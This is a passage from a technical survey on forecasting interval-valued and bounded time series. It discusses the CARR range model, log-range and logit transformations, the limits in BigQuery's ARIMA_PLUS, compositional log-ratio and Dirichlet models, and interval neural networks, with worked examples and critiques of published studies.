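| Google | Guerrero | 5.40 | 3.60 | 6.31 | 0.538 |
| Google | Smearing | 5.40 | 3.60 | 6.31 | 0.538 |
| Google | Bootstrap | 5.40 | 3.59 | 6.32 | 0.537 |

The S&P 500 results match the theory closely. Correction lowers the root mean squared error by about 1% and raises the mean absolute error by about 2%. For Google, it lowers both, though the mean absolute error only slightly. The three corrections are nearly equivalent because the log-range errors are close to normal, so Guerrero's formula is the easiest choice.

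The mean distance error barely changes because most of it comes from errors in the centre, which the correction does not affect. All three corrections score better on the average of coverage and efficiency, and in the simulations the bootstrap's advantage on this score was between 18% and 43%. But corrected forecasts are always wider, and excessive width can raise this average, as it did for the useless forecast of [51, 151], so the squared and absolute errors are better guides.

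### Modelling the mean range directly

Chou (2005), in *Forecasting Financial Volatilities with Extreme Values*, avoids retransformation bias by modelling the mean of the range instead of its logarithm. In the conditional autoregressive range (CARR) model, each range is its expected value, m, multiplied by a random error:

Rₜ = mₜεₜ

mₜ = ω + αRₜ₋₁ + βmₜ₋₁

The error ε is positive and has a mean of one, so the forecast range is simply m. Here the range is the log of the high minus the log of the low, in per cent. For weekly S&P 500 data from April 1982 to October 2003, Chou estimated ω at 0.139, α at 0.242 and β at 0.714. If the expected range last week was 3% and the actual range was 5%, this week's forecast is

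0.139 + 0.242 × 5 + 0.714 × 3 = 3.49%

In the long run, the forecast settles at 0.139/(1 − 0.242 − 0.714), or about 3.16%, close to the observed average of 3.15%.

Positive coefficients keep m positive, as in the constrained centre and range method. The multiplicative errors also keep every simulated range positive, which additive errors do not. Requiring positive coefficients has the same drawback as before when wide ranges tend to precede narrow ones.

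Chou also adds last week's return to the equation for m, with a coefficient of −0.097. A negative coefficient could make the expected range negative, and Chou suggests in a footnote that a log-range model would solve this. The risk is small with these estimates, because a week's range is normally at least as large as its return, and the range's coefficient in this version, 0.236, outweighs the −0.097.

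To estimate the model, the forecaster chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of log mₜ + Rₜ/mₜ over all periods. This is maximum likelihood for exponentially distributed errors, but the estimates are consistent for other distributions too if the equation for m is correct. Software for GARCH, the standard model of changing return variance, can do the calculation if the forecaster enters the square root of the range as the data and leaves the constant out of the mean equation.

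The exponential distribution did not fit the S&P 500 ranges, because very small ranges were much rarer than it implies. The more flexible Weibull distribution fitted much better, though not perfectly. The choice hardly affected the fitted means, which had correlations above 0.99 between the two versions, but it greatly affects simulations. Exponential errors put 18% of simulated ranges below a fifth of their expected value, compared with less than 2% for the estimated Weibull distribution.

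Chou compared the CARR model with a GARCH model of weekly returns, using 100 forecasts at each of five horizons from 1 to 13 weeks. Each model had to predict four measures of volatility, including the weekly range. CARR had the lower root mean squared error in all 20 comparisons. Chou reports the same for the mean absolute error, but in the published figures GARCH has a slightly lower error in two of the 20.

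For the weekly range, these errors favour CARR unfairly, because Chou compares the range with GARCH's forecast of the standard deviation of returns, which is typically smaller, without rescaling the forecast. Regressing the actual range on each forecast removes this problem, because the regression estimates the scale. One week ahead, the CARR forecast explained 22% of the variation in the weekly range and the GARCH forecast 4%. Neither forecast was useful eight weeks ahead.

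The GARCH model also used only weekly closing prices, so the comparison mainly shows that ranges contain useful information about volatility. Chou leaves a comparison with log-range models to future research. Miralles Quirós and Daza Izquierdo later compared the CARR model with other range-based methods on a longer S&P 500 sample. Two range-based models beat GARCH. CARR was the better of the two in falling markets and at average volatility, while a model using Parkinson's range estimator did better in rising markets and when volatility was above or below average.

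The CARR model forecasts the width of an interval but not its location, so a forecaster who needs the low and the high must also forecast the centre. Chou's later version, in *Modeling the Asymmetry of Stock Movements Using Price Ranges*, models the upward range, from the open to the high, separately from the downward range, from the open to the low. Once the open is known, adding the upward range to it and subtracting the downward range from it gives a valid high and low. Ratnayake and Samaranayake instead let the expected range and the error distribution switch between rising and falling markets.

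### Zero ranges and closes at the high

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the log-range does not exist on days when the price never moves. The logit is also undefined when the open or close equals the low or high, which can easily happen because prices move in fixed steps.

Wang and colleagues change the data in these cases. They drop days when trading was suspended and all four prices are recorded as zero. If the open or the close equals the low, they add a random amount to it, and if it equals the high, they subtract a random amount. When a share hits its daily price limit at the open and stays there, all four prices are equal. In that case they first multiply the high by 1.1, along with the close if the price rose or the open if it fell, and then make the random adjustments. Huang, Wang and Wang (2021) recommend the same fixes in *Dimension reduction of open-high-low-close data in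 candlestick chart*, where they use the transformation to summarize data on many products.

The logit is very sensitive to the random amounts. With a range of 4, a close 0.04 below the high has a logit of 4.6, while a close 0.0004 below it has a logit of 9.2. The two prices are practically the same, but the second is a far more extreme observation in a least-squares fit. Wang and colleagues specify only that the adjusted position should be slightly above 0 or slightly below 1.

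The factor of 1.1 is harder to defend. It turns a day without price movement into one with a range of 10%. Chinese shares could usually move by at most 10% from the previous close in these years, so on a day when the price stayed at the upper limit, the altered high is 21% above the previous close, which the market's rules did not allow.

A less drastic fix replaces a zero range with the smallest possible price step and keeps p and q between limits such as 0.01 and 0.99. The forecaster should then try other limits and check that the forecasts hardly change. If zero ranges are common, a separate model for whether the price moves at all would be better.

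Chou's model with the exponential likelihood needs no such fix, because log m + R/m is finite when R is zero. The Weibull version takes the logarithm of the observed range, so it has the same problem as the log-range.

### Mean, range and position in daily temperatures

Daily temperature records often include a mean, which must lie between the minimum and the maximum. Thrasher and colleagues correct the maximum and the range, which keeps the minimum below the maximum but does not involve the mean. The method in Lange (2019), *Trend-preserving bias adjustment and statistical downscaling with ISIMIP3BASD (v1.0)*, covers all three temperatures. It prepares climate simulations for a project that compares models of climate impacts.

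Lange adjusts the mean temperature, the range and the position of the mean within the range:

position = (mean − minimum)/(maximum − minimum)

Suppose a simulated day has a minimum of 10°C, a mean of 15°C and a maximum of 22°C. The range is 12°C and the position is 5/12, or about 0.42. If adjustment changes the mean to 16°C, the range to 10°C and the position to 0.4, the new minimum is 16 − 0.4 × 10 = 12°C and the new maximum is 12 + 10 = 22°C. The minimum, mean and maximum are in the right order for any non-negative range and any position between 0 and 1.

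Lange gets the adjusted values by quantile mapping rather than by taking logarithms or logits, and uses distributions that keep the values within their limits. The range, which cannot be negative, has a Rice distribution, and the position, which stays between 0 and 1, has a beta distribution.

The method treats values at the limits separately. It sets a threshold just inside each limit, such as 0.01 degrees for the range, and uses the observations and the simulated climate change to estimate how often values should fall beyond it. If 2% of ranges should be below 0.01 degrees, it sets the lowest 2% of simulated ranges to zero and adjusts the rest with the fitted distribution. Zero ranges therefore occur about as often as they should, whereas the candlestick transformation removes them from the data and can never forecast one.

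Lange tested the method on four climate models, fitting it to odd-numbered years between 1980 and 2015 and checking it on even-numbered years, and then swapping the two sets. The method reduced biases more than its predecessor in most months and places for all ten climate variables. The gains were smallest, though still considerable, for the three temperature variables.

This test provides little evidence about the value of the transformation itself. The previous version already kept the temperatures in order by rescaling the gaps between the mean and the two extremes, and the new version also changed many other things. Lange cites evidence from Piani and colleagues (2010) that adjusting the three temperatures separately can cause large relative errors in the range and the position, and that adjusting the mean, the range and the position directly minimizes them.

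Correct distributions for these three quantities do not guarantee a correct distribution for the minimum, which also depends on how the three vary together. If cold days have wide ranges in reality but not in the simulation, the coldest minima will still be too warm. Lange planned to adjust the links between variables in version 2.0. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *ISIMIP3BASD* (2022) is version 3.0.2, so the 2019 results are for an older version of the method.

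## Log-ratio methods for series between fixed limits

Neither the log-range nor the candlestick transformation puts an upper limit on the high, so a model that uses either one could still forecast a relative humidity of 105%. A series with both a lower and an upper limit needs a transformation that maps these limits to minus and plus infinity.

### The scaled logit

For a single series x between a and b, the scaled logit does this:

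y = log[(x − a)/(b − x)]

It compares the distance to the lower limit with the distance to the upper one. It is zero halfway between the limits and can take any real value. The forecaster models y with any ordinary method and converts the forecast back with

x = a + (b − a) × exp(y)/[1 + exp(y)]

In the earlier example, a straight trend through 82%, 86%, 90% and 94% gave forecasts of 98% and then 102%. The logits of the four values are 1.52, 1.82, 2.20 and 2.75. A straight line fitted to these gives 3.09 and 3.50 for the next two years, which convert to 95.7% and 97.1%.

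To convert a prediction interval, the forecaster converts its two ends. Hyndman points out that the converted interval has the same coverage as the original, because the scaled logit always rises with x and so preserves quantiles. If the forecast error of the logit has a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval for the fifth year runs from 2.31 to 3.88 on the logit scale, which converts to 91.0% to 98.0%. The converted forecast is 95.7%, so the interval extends 4.7 percentage points below it and 2.3 above. This forecast is a median. The mean is lower, at about 95.3%, because of retransformation bias.

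The scaled logit also assumes that the series becomes less variable near its limits. A small change in y moves x by about (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a) times as much. A standard deviation of 0.4 on the logit scale therefore corresponds to about 10 points when the percentage is 50, but 1.9 points when it is 95. The forecaster can check this assumption by comparing the sizes of past changes at different levels.

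The limits should be values that the series cannot go beyond. Hyndman illustrates the method by supposing that egg prices must stay between 50 and 400 cents a dozen. These limits are fine for an illustration, but a real forecast that used them would give zero probability to a price of 45 or 410 cents.

### Limits in Google's ARIMA_PLUS

Google's ARIMA_PLUS, the forecasting tool in BigQuery, lets the user set a lower limit, an upper limit or both. It transforms the series, forecasts it and converts the forecasts back to the original scale. *ARIMA_PLUS* gives a formula for each of these three cases.

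| Limits | Transformed series | Conversion back |
|---|---|---|
| Both a and b | y = log[(x − a)/(b − x)] | x = a + (b − a) × exp(y)/[1 + exp(y)] |
| Lower limit a only | y = log(x − a) | x = a + exp(y) |
| Upper limit b only | y = log(b − x) | x = b − exp(y) |

When x has only an upper limit, a larger y means a smaller x, so the upper end of the interval for y gives the lower end of the interval for x. The conversions do not correct for retransformation bias.

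The paper's general formula for prediction intervals divides the standard deviation by the number of observations, which would make the intervals far too narrow. Its formulas for forecasts with limits correctly omit this division.

Google Cloud's tutorial *Limit forecasted values for an ARIMA_PLUS time series model* forecasts daily trips from one bicycle-hire station in New York. Without a limit, the forecasts for the following year become negative. Setting a lower limit of zero keeps them positive but doesn't correct their downward trend. The data run from July 2014 to February 2015, so the decline is probably at least partly the normal drop from summer to winter. Seven months of data are too few for the model to estimate the recovery in spring.

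### Compositions and the case for ratios

Many bounded series belong to a composition, which is a set of positive parts that add up to a fixed total, such as the shares of adults who are employed, unemployed or outside the labour force. Forecasting each share with its own scaled logit keeps each forecast between 0 and 100%, but the forecasts may not add up to 100%.

Brunsdon and Smith (1998), in *The Time Series Analysis of Compositional Data*, describe how this problem arose in work on British opinion polls in the 1970s. Smith and others had fitted time-series models to the Conservative and Labour shares. The models did not keep the shares between 0 and 1, and treating the parties separately ignored that one party's gain tends to be another's loss. The statistician Aitchison provided the solution in 1982, when he proposed analysing compositions as logarithms of ratios.

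Correlations between shares are hard to interpret because the total is fixed. If three shares add up to 1, the covariance of the first share with the total must be zero, so

cov(x₁, x₂) + cov(x₁, x₃) = −var(x₁)

At least one of the two covariances has to be negative, even if the quantities behind the shares are unrelated. Another advantage of ratios is that they do not depend on what else the total includes. In February 1991, 57.7% of Australian adults were employed and 6.1% were unemployed. Unemployment was 9.5% of the labour force, but the ratio of unemployed to employed people was 0.105 whichever total is used. The logarithm of a ratio can take any real value, and swapping the two parts only changes its sign.

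### Additive, centred and isometric log-ratios

The additive log-ratio divides every part by one chosen reference part. For D parts, with the last as the reference, the coordinates are

yᵢ = log(xᵢ/x_D), for i = 1, …, D − 1

To convert back, the forecaster exponentiates the coordinates, appends a 1 for the reference part and divides each value by the total. Each coordinate is easy to interpret, and none is redundant. However, distances between compositions depend on the choice of reference, which affects methods such as nearest neighbours.

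The centred log-ratio divides each part by the geometric mean of all the parts, g = (x₁x₂…x_D)^(1/D), and takes the logarithm. It treats all parts equally. The ordinary distance between two sets of centred log-ratios is called the Aitchison distance. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) uses it to score forecasts. The drawback of the centred log-ratio is that the D coordinates always add up to zero, so one is redundant and their covariance matrix lacks the inverse that a standard multivariate normal model requires.

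The isometric log-ratio removes the redundancy by measuring the centred log-ratios along D − 1 perpendicular axes. This preserves the Aitchison distance, but the coordinates can be harder to interpret, and the forecaster has to choose the axes. Wang, Lu and Zhao (2018), in *Aggregating multiple types of complex data in stock market prediction*, give a general formula and use it to turn the daily shares of five emotions in Chinese social media posts into four coordinates. These coordinates help predict whether the Shanghai share index will open higher the next day.

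The Aitchison distance measures relative errors, so when the actual share is 1%, a forecast of 2% counts as about the same size of error as a forecast of 0.5%. A forecaster who cares about errors in percentage points should score the forecasts after converting them back to shares.

### Daily humidity as a three-part composition

An interval between fixed limits also divides a whole into parts. The low and the high split the distance from a to b into three pieces:

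p₁ = (L − a)/(b − a), p₂ = (U − L)/(b − a), p₃ = (b − U)/(b − a)

These add up to 1, and all three are positive exactly when a < L < U < b. Any method that produces valid compositions therefore satisfies the order constraint and both fixed limits. Separate scaled logits for the low and the high would keep both forecasts between the limits, but the forecast low could still exceed the forecast high. The three-part construction directly applies compositional methods to interval data.

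Suppose relative humidity runs from 40% to 85% during a day. The composition is (0.40, 0.45, 0.15). With the gap above the high as the reference, the additive log-ratios are

log(0.40/0.15) = 0.981 and log(0.45/0.15) = 1.099

To convert these back, the forecaster exponentiates them to get 2.667 and 3, includes 1 as the value for the reference, and divides each of the three values by their total, 6.667. This gives 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 again. The low is 40%, and the high is 40 + 45 = 85%.

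A forecast of (−3, 2) would be extreme, but it still gives a valid interval, from 0.6% to 88.2%.

For an interval, a convenient choice of isometric coordinates separates location from width:

location = √(1/2) × log(p₁/p₃)

width = √(2/3) × log[p₂/√(p₁p₃)]

In the example, the location is 0.694 and the width is 0.497. The location is positive because the interval is closer to 100% than to 0%. To convert back, the forecaster first recovers the centred log-ratios:

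- low: location/√2 − width/√6 = 0.288
- range: width × √(2/3) = 0.405
- gap above the high: −location/√2 − width/√6 = −0.693

Exponentiating these gives 1.333, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3.333. Dividing by that total gives 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15.

The location and width coordinates resemble the centre and log-range, but the width coordinate also takes into account the space between the interval and the limits. Intervals from 80% to 95% and from 42.5% to 57.5% both span 15 points, but their width coordinates are −0.23 and −0.85 respectively.

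### Why the reference part does not matter

Brunsdon and Smith show that the choice of reference part does not affect the forecasts of a vector autoregressive moving-average (VARMA) model, which extends a VAR by including past errors. The proof relies on the fact that

log(xᵢ/x_k) = log(xᵢ/x_D) − log(x_k/x_D)

Changing the reference from part D to part k therefore replaces the coordinates with sums and differences of the old ones. If Z is the matrix that does this, the new coordinates are Zy. A VAR with yₜ = Ayₜ₋₁ + error becomes

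Zyₜ = (ZAZ⁻¹)Zyₜ₋₁ + Z × error

This is another VAR with the same number of lags. Its forecast is Z times the old forecast, so it converts back to the same composition. The same reasoning applies to moving-average terms and explains why a VAR on the low and the high gives the same forecasts as one on the centre and range.

As in that case, the equivalence depends on leaving the coefficients unrestricted. Suppose there are three parts, and each additive log-ratio depends only on its own past, with slopes of 0.9 and 0.5. If part 2 becomes the reference, the first new coordinate is y₁ − y₂, and its forecast is

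0.9y₁ − 0.5y₂ = 0.9(y₁ − y₂) + 0.4y₂

It now also depends on y₂, so a model with separate equations for the new coordinates would give different forecasts. Katz notes the same limitation for isometric log-ratios. Priors or penalties on individual coefficients also break the equivalence unless the forecaster transforms them to match.

Restricting the model can still improve forecasts. In Katz's application, with ten parts, separate equations forecast more accurately than unrestricted ones at every reported horizon. The unrestricted model had 162 coefficients on past values and errors, compared with 18 for the separate equations, and at most 84 months of data were available to estimate them. A forecaster who restricts the model should try more than one reference part or set of axes and compare the forecasts.

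### Forecasts of the Australian labour force

Brunsdon and Smith applied the method to monthly proportions of Australians who were employed, unemployed or outside the labour force. They fitted a seasonal VARMA model to changes in the additive log-ratios from February 1978 to January 1991, then forecast the next six months.

| Month in 1991 | Employed, actual | Employed, forecast | Unemployed, actual | Unemployed, forecast |
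|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 57.7% | 57.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| March | 57.7% | 58.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| April | 57.6% | 58.3% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| May | 57.5% | 58.2% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| June | 57.2% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| July | 56.5% (official forecast) | 58.1% | 5.9% (official forecast) | 5.5% |

The 95% forecast regions contained the actual composition in four of the five months with real data, all but March. They did not contain July's official forecast. Brunsdon and Smith suggest that their method detected that the July figures were not real observations. A simpler explanation is that the model overestimated employment in every month, and by more in May and June than in February.

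The forecasts were reasonably close, but they are a weak test of the transformation. One month ahead, the errors in the log-ratio of unemployed people to those outside the labour force had a standard deviation of about 4%. For an unemployment share of 6%, that is roughly a quarter of a percentage point, so an ordinary VAR of the shares would not have forecast a negative value either. Brunsdon and Smith did not compare the two models. They also set near-zero coefficients to zero and refitted the model, so their result about the reference part does not strictly apply to the final version.

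Brunsdon and Smith warn that forecast distributions can have several peaks when the log-ratios are highly variable, and that the mean may then be an unlikely value. For one share with a median of 50%, this happens when the standard deviation of the logit exceeds √2, or about 1.4. If the logit follows a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of 0.4, the forecast passes this threshold after 13 steps. The distribution then has a peak on each side of its 50% mean, and the peaks move towards 0% and 100% as the horizon lengthens. Brunsdon and Smith consider such variable series rare in labour-force statistics.

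### Observations that touch a limit

The logarithm is undefined when a part is zero. In the humidity example, this happens when the high reaches 100%, the low reaches 0%, or the two are equal. A day's maximum humidity can easily reach 100% in fog.

Brunsdon and Smith suggest replacing a zero with the midpoint of the range of values that round to zero. If the data have one decimal place, any value below 0.05 rounds to zero, so they would use 0.025. For humidity in whole percentages, a recorded high of 100 means the humidity was at least 99.5, so the replacement would be 99.75.

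As with the candlestick logits, the replacement value can have a large effect. If the low is 60% and a high of 100% is replaced by 99.75%, the log-ratio of the low to the gap above the high is log(60/0.25) = 5.5. If the sensor recorded one decimal place, the replacement would be 99.975% and the log-ratio 7.8. This difference of 2.3 comes only from rounding, yet it is about twice the change of 1.1 produced by a real rise in the high from 85% to 95%. Brunsdon and Smith expect replacement to work well when there are few zeros, but the forecaster should again try several values.

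ARIMA_PLUS instead leaves out any observation at or beyond a limit, according to Google Cloud's *The CREATE MODEL statement for ARIMA_PLUS models*. This suits impossible values, such as a humidity of 120% from a faulty sensor, but it distorts data in which the limit is a normal outcome. Suppose a shop sells nothing on three days out of ten and 10 units on each of the others. Average sales are 7 units a day, but a model with a lower limit of zero is fitted only to the days with sales of 10. Setting the limit at −1 would keep the zeros in the data, though some forecasts might then fall below zero and need clipping.

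As with frequent zero ranges, a series that often touches a limit needs a separate model for whether it touches the limit, because a log-ratio model gives zero probability to a high of exactly 100%, however often it occurs.

### Dirichlet models

Dirichlet models put a probability distribution directly on the shares instead of assuming normal errors in the log-ratios. The Dirichlet distribution has a mean for each share, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and a single precision φ, which controls how closely the shares cluster around their means:

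variance of share i = μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)/(φ + 1)

covariance of shares i and j = −μᵢμⱼ/(φ + 1)

Every draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a valid composition. In a Dirichlet autoregressive moving-average model, the log-ratios of the means depend on past log-ratios, much as in a VARMA, so the two models differ mainly in the distribution of their errors. One step ahead, the Dirichlet model gives the mean shares directly, without retransformation bias.

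The Dirichlet model has one precision to estimate, where a normal model of the log-ratios of seven shares has 21 variances and covariances. The single precision also makes the model inflexible, because any two shares must have a negative covariance. Brunsdon and Smith criticize this structure because it allows no dependence beyond what the fixed total requires.

For an interval, the restriction also fixes the correlation between the low and the high. The low is the first share and the high is one minus the third, so their correlation is

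√{μ₁μ₃/[(1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₃)]}

With means of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the correlation between the low and the high is 0.34 for any value of the precision φ, even if moist air usually raises both together. If φ is 50, the standard deviation is 6.9 points for the low and 5.0 points for the high, and a higher φ shrinks both. A log-ratio VAR estimates the dependence between the low and the high from the data.

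Dirichlet models do not solve the problem of zeros, because their likelihood and equations for the means use logarithms of the observed shares. Katz and Weiss (2025), in *A Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Conditional Heteroskedasticity Model for Forecasting Currency Shares*, mention zero-augmented distributions as an alternative for data with zeros.

### Energy shares

*Forecasting the U.S. Renewable-Energy Mix* (Katz, 2025) compares a Dirichlet model with a VAR on additive log-ratios, both with two lags and seasonal terms. The data are monthly shares of U.S. renewable energy from January 2010 to January 2025 for seven sources: hydropower, geothermal, solar, wind, wood, waste and biofuels. Katz forecasts up to 12 months ahead from each of 61 consecutive months, starting in January 2019.

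The table gives two scores, and lower values are better for both. The continuous ranked probability score measures the whole forecast distribution and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. The point error is the Aitchison distance divided by √7.

| Months ahead | Probability score × 1,000: Dirichlet | VAR | Seasonal naive | Point error: Dirichlet | VAR | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
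| 1 | 4.49 | 6.15 | 11.4 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.145 |
| 6 | 6.84 | 9.68 | 11.9 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.149 |
| 12 | 8.41 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 0.162 | 0.141 | 0.148 |

The Dirichlet model had the better probability score at every horizon, by 21% to 30%. Its point forecasts were slightly more accurate than the VAR's for the first few months, but less accurate from month 7. From month 10, they were also less accurate than repeating the shares from a year earlier.

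Katz attributes the VAR's weaker probability scores to overly wide forecast distributions, but reports coverage only for the Dirichlet model. That model's 90% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one month ahead and 98.5% a year ahead, so they were also too wide at long horizons. Katz used priors that pull the Dirichlet model's coefficients towards zero, but estimated the VAR by least squares, with 23 coefficients per equation and only 109 months of data at the first starting point. Some of the Dirichlet model's advantage may therefore come from the priors.

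### Currency shares

Katz and Weiss forecast the daily shares of different currencies in Airbnb's fees. They divided the data into four regions, each with five main currencies and an "other" category. They chose and fit the models on data from January 2017 to September 2020, then forecast the 92 days from October to December 2020.

In one Dirichlet model, the precision depended only on the calendar. In another, it also depended on recent forecast errors, as the variance of returns does in GARCH models. The other two models used additive log-ratios with normal errors, one with fixed coefficients and one with coefficients that changed over time. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, summed over the six shares.

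| Region | Dirichlet, responsive precision | Dirichlet, calendar precision | Log-ratio VARMA | Log-ratio VARMA, changing coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.84 | 7.65 | 5.20 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 13.55 | 14.71 | 17.13 | 14.68 |
| 3 | 16.23 | 20.17 | 23.70 | 20.73 |
| 4 | 11.21 | 15.25 | 16.53 | 12.22 |

The Dirichlet model with responsive precision had the lowest total error in every region. Its 95% intervals contained between 87% and 92% of outcomes, while those of the log-ratio model with changing coefficients contained as few as 65%.

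These results are stronger evidence for responsive precision than for the Dirichlet distribution. The Dirichlet model with calendar precision beat the ordinary log-ratio VARMA in three regions but was much worse in Region 1. Katz and Weiss did not test a log-ratio model whose error variance responds to recent errors, which would have separated the two effects. Each region had only one 92-day test period, and all four periods fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

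Their simulations suggest that the choice of distribution matters little by itself. They generated data from a Dirichlet model and from a log-ratio model, and to each they added either misreported observations or a temporary change in the coefficients. The ordinary log-ratio VARMA had a slightly lower root mean squared error than the Dirichlet model with calendar precision in all four cases, even when the data came from a Dirichlet model. The responsive version was the most accurate in all four, but it beat the next best model by only 0.2% to 1.3%.

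Sudden changes in the shares can matter more. In the 2026 paper, Katz forecast how far ahead Airbnb customers booked, one month at a time from July 2020 to January 2021, using three Dirichlet models in four regions. Adding an abrupt shift at the start of the pandemic reduced the average Aitchison distance from 1.21 to 0.93, and a gradual shift reduced it to 0.92. The 80% intervals contained 54% of outcomes without a shift, 66% with the abrupt shift and 80% with the gradual one. The gradual shift had no such advantage for the lengths of guests' stays, which partly returned to their earlier pattern. Its intervals contained 86% of those outcomes, and the abrupt shift's contained 83%.

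Katz is an author of all three studies and helped develop the Bayesian Dirichlet model they use, so a comparison by other researchers would be valuable.

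## Neural networks for intervals

A neural network can forecast any of the transformed series described so far, as the convolutional network for carbon prices does, and converting the forecasts back guarantees valid prices. A network can also work directly with lows and highs. Whether the forecast low stays below the forecast high then depends on the network's weights, training loss or output layer.

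The simplest common network, the multilayer perceptron, has a layer of hidden units between its inputs and outputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a curve such as tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the loss.

### The interval multilayer perceptron

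Muñoz, Maté and colleagues (2007), in *iMLP*, introduced a network whose inputs and outputs are intervals and whose weights are ordinary numbers. They used it to forecast intervals of daily electricity prices. If predictor i has centre cᵢ and half-range hᵢ, hidden unit j first computes an interval with centre aⱼ and half-range dⱼ:

aⱼ = bⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼcᵢ, dⱼ = Σ |wᵢⱼ|hᵢ

It then applies tanh to both ends of this interval. The result has centre Aⱼ and half-range Dⱼ:

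Aⱼ = ½[tanh(aⱼ + dⱼ) + tanh(aⱼ − dⱼ)]

Dⱼ = ½[tanh(aⱼ + dⱼ) − tanh(aⱼ − dⱼ)]

The output layer combines the hidden units in the same way:

forecast centre = v₀ + Σ vⱼAⱼ, forecast half-range = Σ |vⱼ|Dⱼ

The forecast half-range cannot be negative. Observed half-ranges are never negative, and dⱼ multiplies them by the absolute values of the weights, so dⱼ is never negative either. This makes aⱼ + dⱼ at least as large as aⱼ − dⱼ. Because tanh is an increasing function, Dⱼ is also never negative, and the output layer again multiplies by the absolute values of its weights.

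Suppose there is one predictor with centre 0.2 and half-range 0.4, and one hidden unit with w = −1.5 and b = 0.1. Then a is −0.2 and d is 0.6, so the interval runs from −0.8 to 0.4, and tanh maps it to [−0.66, 0.38]. With v = −2 and v₀ = 0, the forecast is [−0.76, 1.33], and its bounds are in the right order even though both weights are negative.

The guarantee holds if the forecaster scales the half-ranges by dividing them by a positive constant. The proof fails if the forecaster subtracts their average, a routine step before training a network, because half-ranges below the average become negative.

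### What the absolute weights cost

The half-range has no intercept, so if every predictor has a range of zero, the forecast range is zero too. The centre and half-range also share their weights, as in the basic set-arithmetic regression, although they may need different ones.

Sharing also makes training harder. Consider a single weight w without the tanh curve, so that the forecast centre is wc and the forecast half-range is |w|h. Suppose the data favour a slope of 0.2 for the centre and 1 for the half-range, and the loss is

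(w − 0.2)² + (|w| − 1)²

The loss is lowest at w = 0.6, where it is 0.32, but it has a second minimum of 0.72 at w = −0.4. If training starts with a negative weight, gradient descent stops at −0.4, because reaching 0.6 would mean passing through zero, where the loss is 1.04. The forecast centre then moves in the wrong direction. Separate non-negative weights for the half-range would avoid this and fit both slopes exactly.

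*Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) describes two related designs for engineering simulations. Interval bound propagation, which computer scientists developed to check how a network responds to small changes in its inputs, uses the same absolute weights. The other design uses intervals as weights. A weight of [0.9, 1.1] turns an input of exactly 2 into [1.8, 2.2], so the forecast can have a positive range even when the predictors have none. Training must keep the lower end of every weight below its upper end.

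### Penalizing crossings during training

Yang, Lin and Zhang, in *Interval-valued Data Prediction via Regularized Artificial Neural Network* (2018), leave the weights unrestricted and add a penalty to the loss. Their network takes the lows and highs of all predictors, passes them through a shared hidden layer and has separate outputs for the forecast low and high. For N observations, the loss is

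(1/2N) Σ [(L − L̂)² + (U − Û)² + λ max(0, L̂ − Û)²]

The last term is zero for a valid forecast and grows with the square of the crossing. If the actual interval is [99, 103] and the forecast has a low of 102 and a high of 100, the squared errors move the low down and the high up, each in proportion to its error of 3. With λ = 1, the penalty increases that 3 to 5 for both bounds, so training corrects them faster than it would without the penalty.

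The penalty does not guarantee valid forecasts, even for the training data. Suppose the fit to other days pulls one day's forecast towards a lower bound that exceeds the upper bound by g, as strongly as an ordinary squared error would. Minimizing the total loss leaves a gap of g/(1 + 2λ), which is a third of g when λ is 1 and about a twentieth when λ is 10, but never zero. Penalizing the size of the crossing instead of its square can remove the gap completely if the penalty's weight is large enough.

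New data are a bigger problem, because the penalty applies only to pairs in the training data. In the earlier example of straight trends, the fitted low and high are in order on all four observed days, so the penalty is zero for any λ. A linear network still forecasts a low of 22 and a high of 21 for day 7.

Faza and colleagues write that a moderate λ prevents most crossings with little loss of accuracy and that a large λ makes the network behave like one with non-negative range weights. The first claim is plausible, but they present it as part of the method's description, not as an experimental result. The second is misleading because, however large λ is, the network can keep negative weights that cause no crossings in the training data. The penalty is therefore closer to Giordani's restriction on fitted ranges.

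The penalty is also easy to get wrong. If the forecaster rescales the low and the high separately, a valid pair may have a scaled low of 0.75 and a scaled high of 0.5, and the penalty would distort it. One of Faza and colleagues' printed formulas has the forecast bounds reversed, so it penalizes valid ranges instead of crossings.

### Yang, Lin and Zhang's experiments

Yang and colleagues compared their network with five other methods on four data sets:

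- a simulation with one predictor and linear relationships (300 observations)
- a simulation with two predictors and non-linear relationships (300 observations)
- 264 mushroom species, with the thickness of the stem predicted from its length and the width of the cap
- daily minimum and maximum particulate pollution at a Hong Kong monitoring station in 2016, predicted from three other pollutants.

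For the first three, they trained each method on a random 80% of the data, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over 30 repetitions. For the pollution data, they trained on the first 60% of the year and tested on the rest. Both networks had two to five hidden units.

The table gives the mean Hausdorff distance, followed in brackets by the root mean squared errors of the low and the high.

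| Method | Linear simulation | Non-linear simulation | Mushrooms | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained centre and range | 1.05 (0.95, 1.14) | 1.33 (1.40, 1.37) | 0.75 (0.56, 1.09) | 18.9 (13.8, 19.9) |
| Giordani's method | 2.20 (2.02, 2.20) | 1.43 (1.58, 1.58) | 0.74 (0.54, 1.06) | 18.3 (13.5, 19.7) |
| Kernel regression | 1.08 (0.90, 1.23) | 2.34 (2.52, 2.53) | 0.80 (0.54, 1.06) | 17.8 (12.7, 19.5) |
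| Support vector regression | 0.94 (0.93, 1.14) | 1.16 (1.21, 1.19) | 1.02 (0.90, 1.52) | 20.6 (14.8, 21.8) |
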